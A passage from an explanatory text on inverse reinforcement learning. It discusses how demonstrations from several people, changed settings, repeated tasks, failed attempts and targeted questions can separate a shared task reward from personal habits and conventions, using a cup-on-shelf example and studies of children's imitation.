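Let D be the second person's value for having the cup on the shelf minus the value for having it on the table. That person's choices are compatible with any D, as long as:

- moving the cup up costs 0.5D,
- moving it down costs 2 − 0.5D, and
- leaving it on the shelf earns ln(0.88/0.50) + 0.5D, or 0.57 + 0.5D, more per step than leaving it on the table.

If D is 0, this person can move the cup up without effort, but moving it down takes effort. If D is 2, both moves take the same effort and the person wants the cup on the shelf. The first person ignores the future and moves the cup 27% of the time, which is possible only if the penalty for moving is ln(0.73/0.27), or 1, in both directions. D must therefore be 2, and the reward per step is 1.57 higher with the cup on the shelf than on the table.

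### A test for whether two people are enough

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the requirement of sufficiently different circumstances into a calculation. Let Tₐ¹ and Tₐ² be the matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two people's environments, and I the identity matrix. For each action, write the matrices

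I − γ₁Tₐ¹ and I − γ₂Tₐ²

side by side, then stack the results for all actions. The two people determine the shared reward up to a constant if and only if this large matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank is the number of independent equations, and there are 2n unknown values, one per state for each person. One always stays free because of the constant.

In the cup case, n is 2 and the rank is 3, as required. If moving the cup and leaving it had the same effect, the rank would be only 2, and no number of recordings would be enough to identify the shared intent.

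Passing the test does not guarantee a good estimate. In the cup case, errors in the measured choices are magnified in inverse proportion to the difference between the discount factors. Two people with factors of 0.50 and 0.49 would pass the test, but a good estimate would require an enormous number of recordings. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a stricter version of the test for learners that have only estimated the transition probabilities.

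Their simulations confirm the theory. On a grid of 100 squares, the behavior of two experts was enough to identify the reward when random disturbances affected 40% of one expert's moves and 20% of the other's. It was also enough when the two experts had different discount factors on the same grid.

Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward stays ambiguous, however many people take part, if it may depend on a variable that changes independently of the other variables and of what people do, such as the weather. We cannot tell from people's choices whether they like sunshine for its own sake, because their choices don't affect it. The reward remained ambiguous in a grid with wind for the same reason. But after observing four experts in different winds, the researchers could still train a policy that was optimal in other winds, because every reward that fitted the experts' behaviour led to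 the same behaviour there.

Restricting the reward to a short list of features can also remove the ambiguity. In a simulated investment problem with 400 states, the rank was 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Once Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, two experts were enough to determine it exactly. For the cup, an engineer could list only its final position, which would exclude the right hand from the reward, but this assumes that the right hand doesn't matter instead of inferring it from the demonstrations.

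### Unknown patience and personal preferences

These theorems require the learner to know each person's discount factor, which nobody can observe in a recording. Yao and colleagues show that if the assumed factors are wrong, either no common reward fits, or exactly one fits and it may be the wrong one. The second outcome is more dangerous because nothing signals an error. In the cup case, a learner that assumes 0.9 for the more patient person instead of 0.5 still finds a perfect fit, but concludes that the shelf's reward is only 0.68 higher per step instead of 1.57.

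In one of their simulated tasks with two experts, Yao and colleagues found a perfectly fitting reward for every pair of discount factors they tried. About 40% of these rewards led to poor behaviour in new versions of the task. With three experts, only the true discount factors allowed a perfect fit in all three tasks they tested. Adding people helps here because each person adds more equations than unknowns. However, the researchers knew the experts' policies exactly. A learner that estimates them from recordings must tolerate small mismatches, so it will accept more wrong answers.

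More importantly for demonstrations by many people, all of these results assume a single reward with no personal part. A small personal preference can make the answer wrong without any warning. Suppose the first person in the cup case finds moving a cup up slightly easier than the other person does (a penalty of 0.5) and moving it down slightly harder (a penalty of 1.5). This person moves it up 38% of the time and down 18%. The learner still finds a common reward that fits both people perfectly, but now D is 1 and the shelf's advantage is 1.07.

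Even without such preferences, the recovered reward contains everything the people have in common, including their conventions. If both always use the right hand, it follows from the theorems that both value using it. Recording each person in several environments could determine every total Rᵢ up to a constant, but it would not narrow down h, which only a different kind of evidence can determine.

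### The same people in changed settings

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity arises when different rewards lead to the same behaviour in every environment, so no observation can remove it. Experimental ambiguity exists only because the learner has not seen the person in enough environments. To resolve the second kind, Amin and Singh propose asking for more demonstrations in chosen conditions, such as having a driver cross several kinds of terrain.

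In the cup example, a team could move the cup far enough to the left that reaching it with the right hand takes two extra seconds. If people switch hands, using the right hand matters less to them than saving two seconds, so it is not a strict requirement. Any mild preference that remains could be a habit or a minor part of the task, since careful people also compromise on minor parts of a task when those parts take too much time or effort.

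A change in setting can also suggest that an action had a reason other than the task. In a 2002 experiment described in *What’s Special about Human Imitation*, 14-month-old infants watched an adult turn on a light with her forehead. The infants copied her if her hands had been free, but used their own hands if a cloth had covered hers. On one reading, they inferred that an adult with free hands must have had a reason to use her head. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) reject that reading in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*. They varied how much the surroundings attracted attention and got the opposite of what that reading predicts.

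The inference is sound for a learner, whether or not infants make it. An action reveals a preference only over the alternatives that were available. If all ten people had been holding a phone in the left hand, their use of the right hand would not be evidence about the task or their habits.

### The same people across tasks

A habit usually follows a person from task to task, while the goal changes. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses this to learn what a person cares about in general. The total reward in each task is θ + R, where the learner knows the task's own reward R but not the fixed personal reward θ. The paper's examples of what θ might contain include staying healthy and obeying the law.

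If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1 in every state, and the person can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state worth 0. The first task adds nothing for staying, so if the person stays, θ is at least 0 there. The second task subtracts 0.5 for staying, so if the person leaves, θ is at most 0.5. Each task halves the remaining range, so seven tasks determine θ to within 0.01, and a single task can test all states at once. A team could measure how strongly a person prefers the right hand in the same way, by increasing the reward for placing the cup with the left.

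If the learner cannot choose the tasks, it may never find θ. For example, the same task might come up every day, and the robot could then succeed by copying. But Amin and colleagues prove that an algorithm that learns from each correction makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) serious mistakes, whatever tasks arrive, where d is the number of unknowns in θ and ε is the tolerance.

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, tested a related idea on a simulated robot arm. They also assumed that the task rewards were known, and used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to find a "common-sense" reward that applied in every task. In one version, this reward was highest when the robot's hand moved at a target speed. The demonstrators were simulated experts trained on the sum of the task reward and the common-sense reward.

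A policy can imitate well even when the reward learned alongside it is wrong. When Glazer and colleagues used demonstrations of a single task, the policy learned the right speed during training, but the learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true one. A new policy trained on that reward did not reach the right speed, even on the same task.

Varying the target's position within one task helped only within that task. New policies reached 82–93% of the intended speed when the target was in a new position, but only 20–50% in other tasks. When the researchers used demonstrations of several different tasks, the correlation rose to 0.88 on a task not among them. A new policy for that task had an average speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for a policy trained on the task reward alone.

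Both methods work because someone supplies the task reward. If it is unknown, person i's total reward in task t is Tₜ + Pᵢ, and a learner can add h to every task reward and subtract it from every personal one without changing the total. For example, if people use the right hand in twenty tasks, they may do so from habit, or all twenty tasks may require it. The second would be a strange coincidence, so recording many tasks makes a habit more plausible, but the data alone do not rule out the coincidence. Persistence across tasks also does not distinguish a habit from a rule that people want a robot to respect, such as not spilling things.

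### People from elsewhere

A team can recognize a convention once a demonstrator departs from it. About one person in ten is left-handed, so there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten randomly chosen demonstrators will all be right-handed. With thirty, the chance falls to 4%. But if every trainee in one place learns a convention from the same instructor, recruiting more people from there will not reveal it. The team needs people who learned the task somewhere else.

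If a left-hander joins the ten people and puts the cup on the shelf with the left hand, the new demonstration shows that the task can be done without the right hand. The split between shared and personal rewards is still not unique, because the shared reward can keep giving 2 for using the right hand while a personal reward of −2 cancels it for the newcomer. An absolute-value penalty on the personal rewards, with equal weights, would choose this split because the median of the eleven people's rewards for using the right hand is still 2.

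A different rule would take the smallest of the eleven rewards instead of the median, so that only what every demonstrator values counts as shared. One left-handed demonstrator would then be enough to exclude a preference for the right hand. But avoiding spills would also be excluded if one person didn't mind spilling, even though the other ten take care not to. People from another community may even have a different intent, such as leaving the cup upside down to keep dust out, so someone has to check that they are trying to achieve the same thing as the other demonstrators.

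### Failed attempts

Datasets that contain only successes show what people did, but not which steps mattered. Failures can reveal this if they lack a necessary step. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues (2011), in *Children's imitation of causal action sequences*, tested whether preschool children use such evidence. An experimenter showed each child a toy and said that it played music but that she didn't know how. She then tried five sequences of three actions, such as squeezing, pulling and shaking, and performed each sequence twice. The toy played after only some of the sequences. Then the child had a turn.

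Eighty-one children, with an average age of four and a half, saw one of three patterns. The letters stand for different actions, and the last four columns count what the 27 children in each group did:

| Group | Music | No music | A whole successful sequence | Only BC | Only C | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | ABC three times | DEC, EDC | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| BC | ABC, DBC, EBC | ADC, AEC | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
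| C | ABC, DBC, EBC, ADC, AEC | None | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

In the BC group, the first action varied among the successful sequences, and sequences failed when C did not come right after B. Seven children concluded that B and C were enough and performed only those two, a sequence that nobody had shown them on its own. The C group saw the same actions, but every sequence worked. None of those children performed only BC, and eight performed only C. The difference between the groups must therefore come from the outcomes.

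The ABC group had the same problem as a learner facing a convention. Action A occurred in every success, and no sequence contained B and C without it, so the children could not tell whether A was necessary. Most of them copied it. To tell whether the right hand is necessary, a learner would need to see an attempt that used the left hand but was otherwise the same.

Ten children in the BC group still copied three actions. They had some reason to, because the toy might have needed a first action, no matter which one. Buchsbaum and colleagues describe the children's choices with a Bayesian model that weighs the expectations that few sequences cause the music and that adults rarely make useless movements. The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.93.

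In a second experiment, 27 other children saw the BC pattern from an experimenter who said that she knew the toy and would show them how it worked. Fourteen copied a whole successful sequence, and none performed only BC. If a teacher chooses every action to inform the learner, all three actions she shows probably matter. People who record demonstrations for a robot are also teaching, but they seldom plan each movement with the learner in mind. A robot that assumed they did would mistake more of their habits for requirements.

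The experiment used one person who varied her actions on purpose, whereas real demonstrators have stable habits that occur together. Beginners may skip tapping the cup and also grip it badly. If their cups spill more often, a learner could wrongly conclude that tapping prevents spilling.

### Asking and intervening

A team could avoid that confusion by instructing each person to tap the cup in a random half of the attempts. Skill is then the same on average with and without the tap, so any consistent difference in spilling comes from the tap. If cups spill in 2% of attempts with the tap and 10% without it, about 130 attempts of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. The team could test the right hand in the same way, or have the robot try with its left hand.

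Such tests can show what success physically requires if someone has already defined it, but not what people care about. For example, a person can put a cup on the shelf with the left hand and still displease everyone in a household where using the right hand is a matter of manners.

A question can settle that, but its wording matters. Reward-learning methods often have people choose which of two recordings they prefer. If the recordings differ only in which hand is used, ten right-handed people may all choose the right-handed one, which again reveals only their totals Rᵢ. It is more useful to ask them whether the job would count as properly done if someone placed the cup with the left hand. If all ten answer yes, the preference for the right hand belongs in their personal rewards, even though all of them use it every time.
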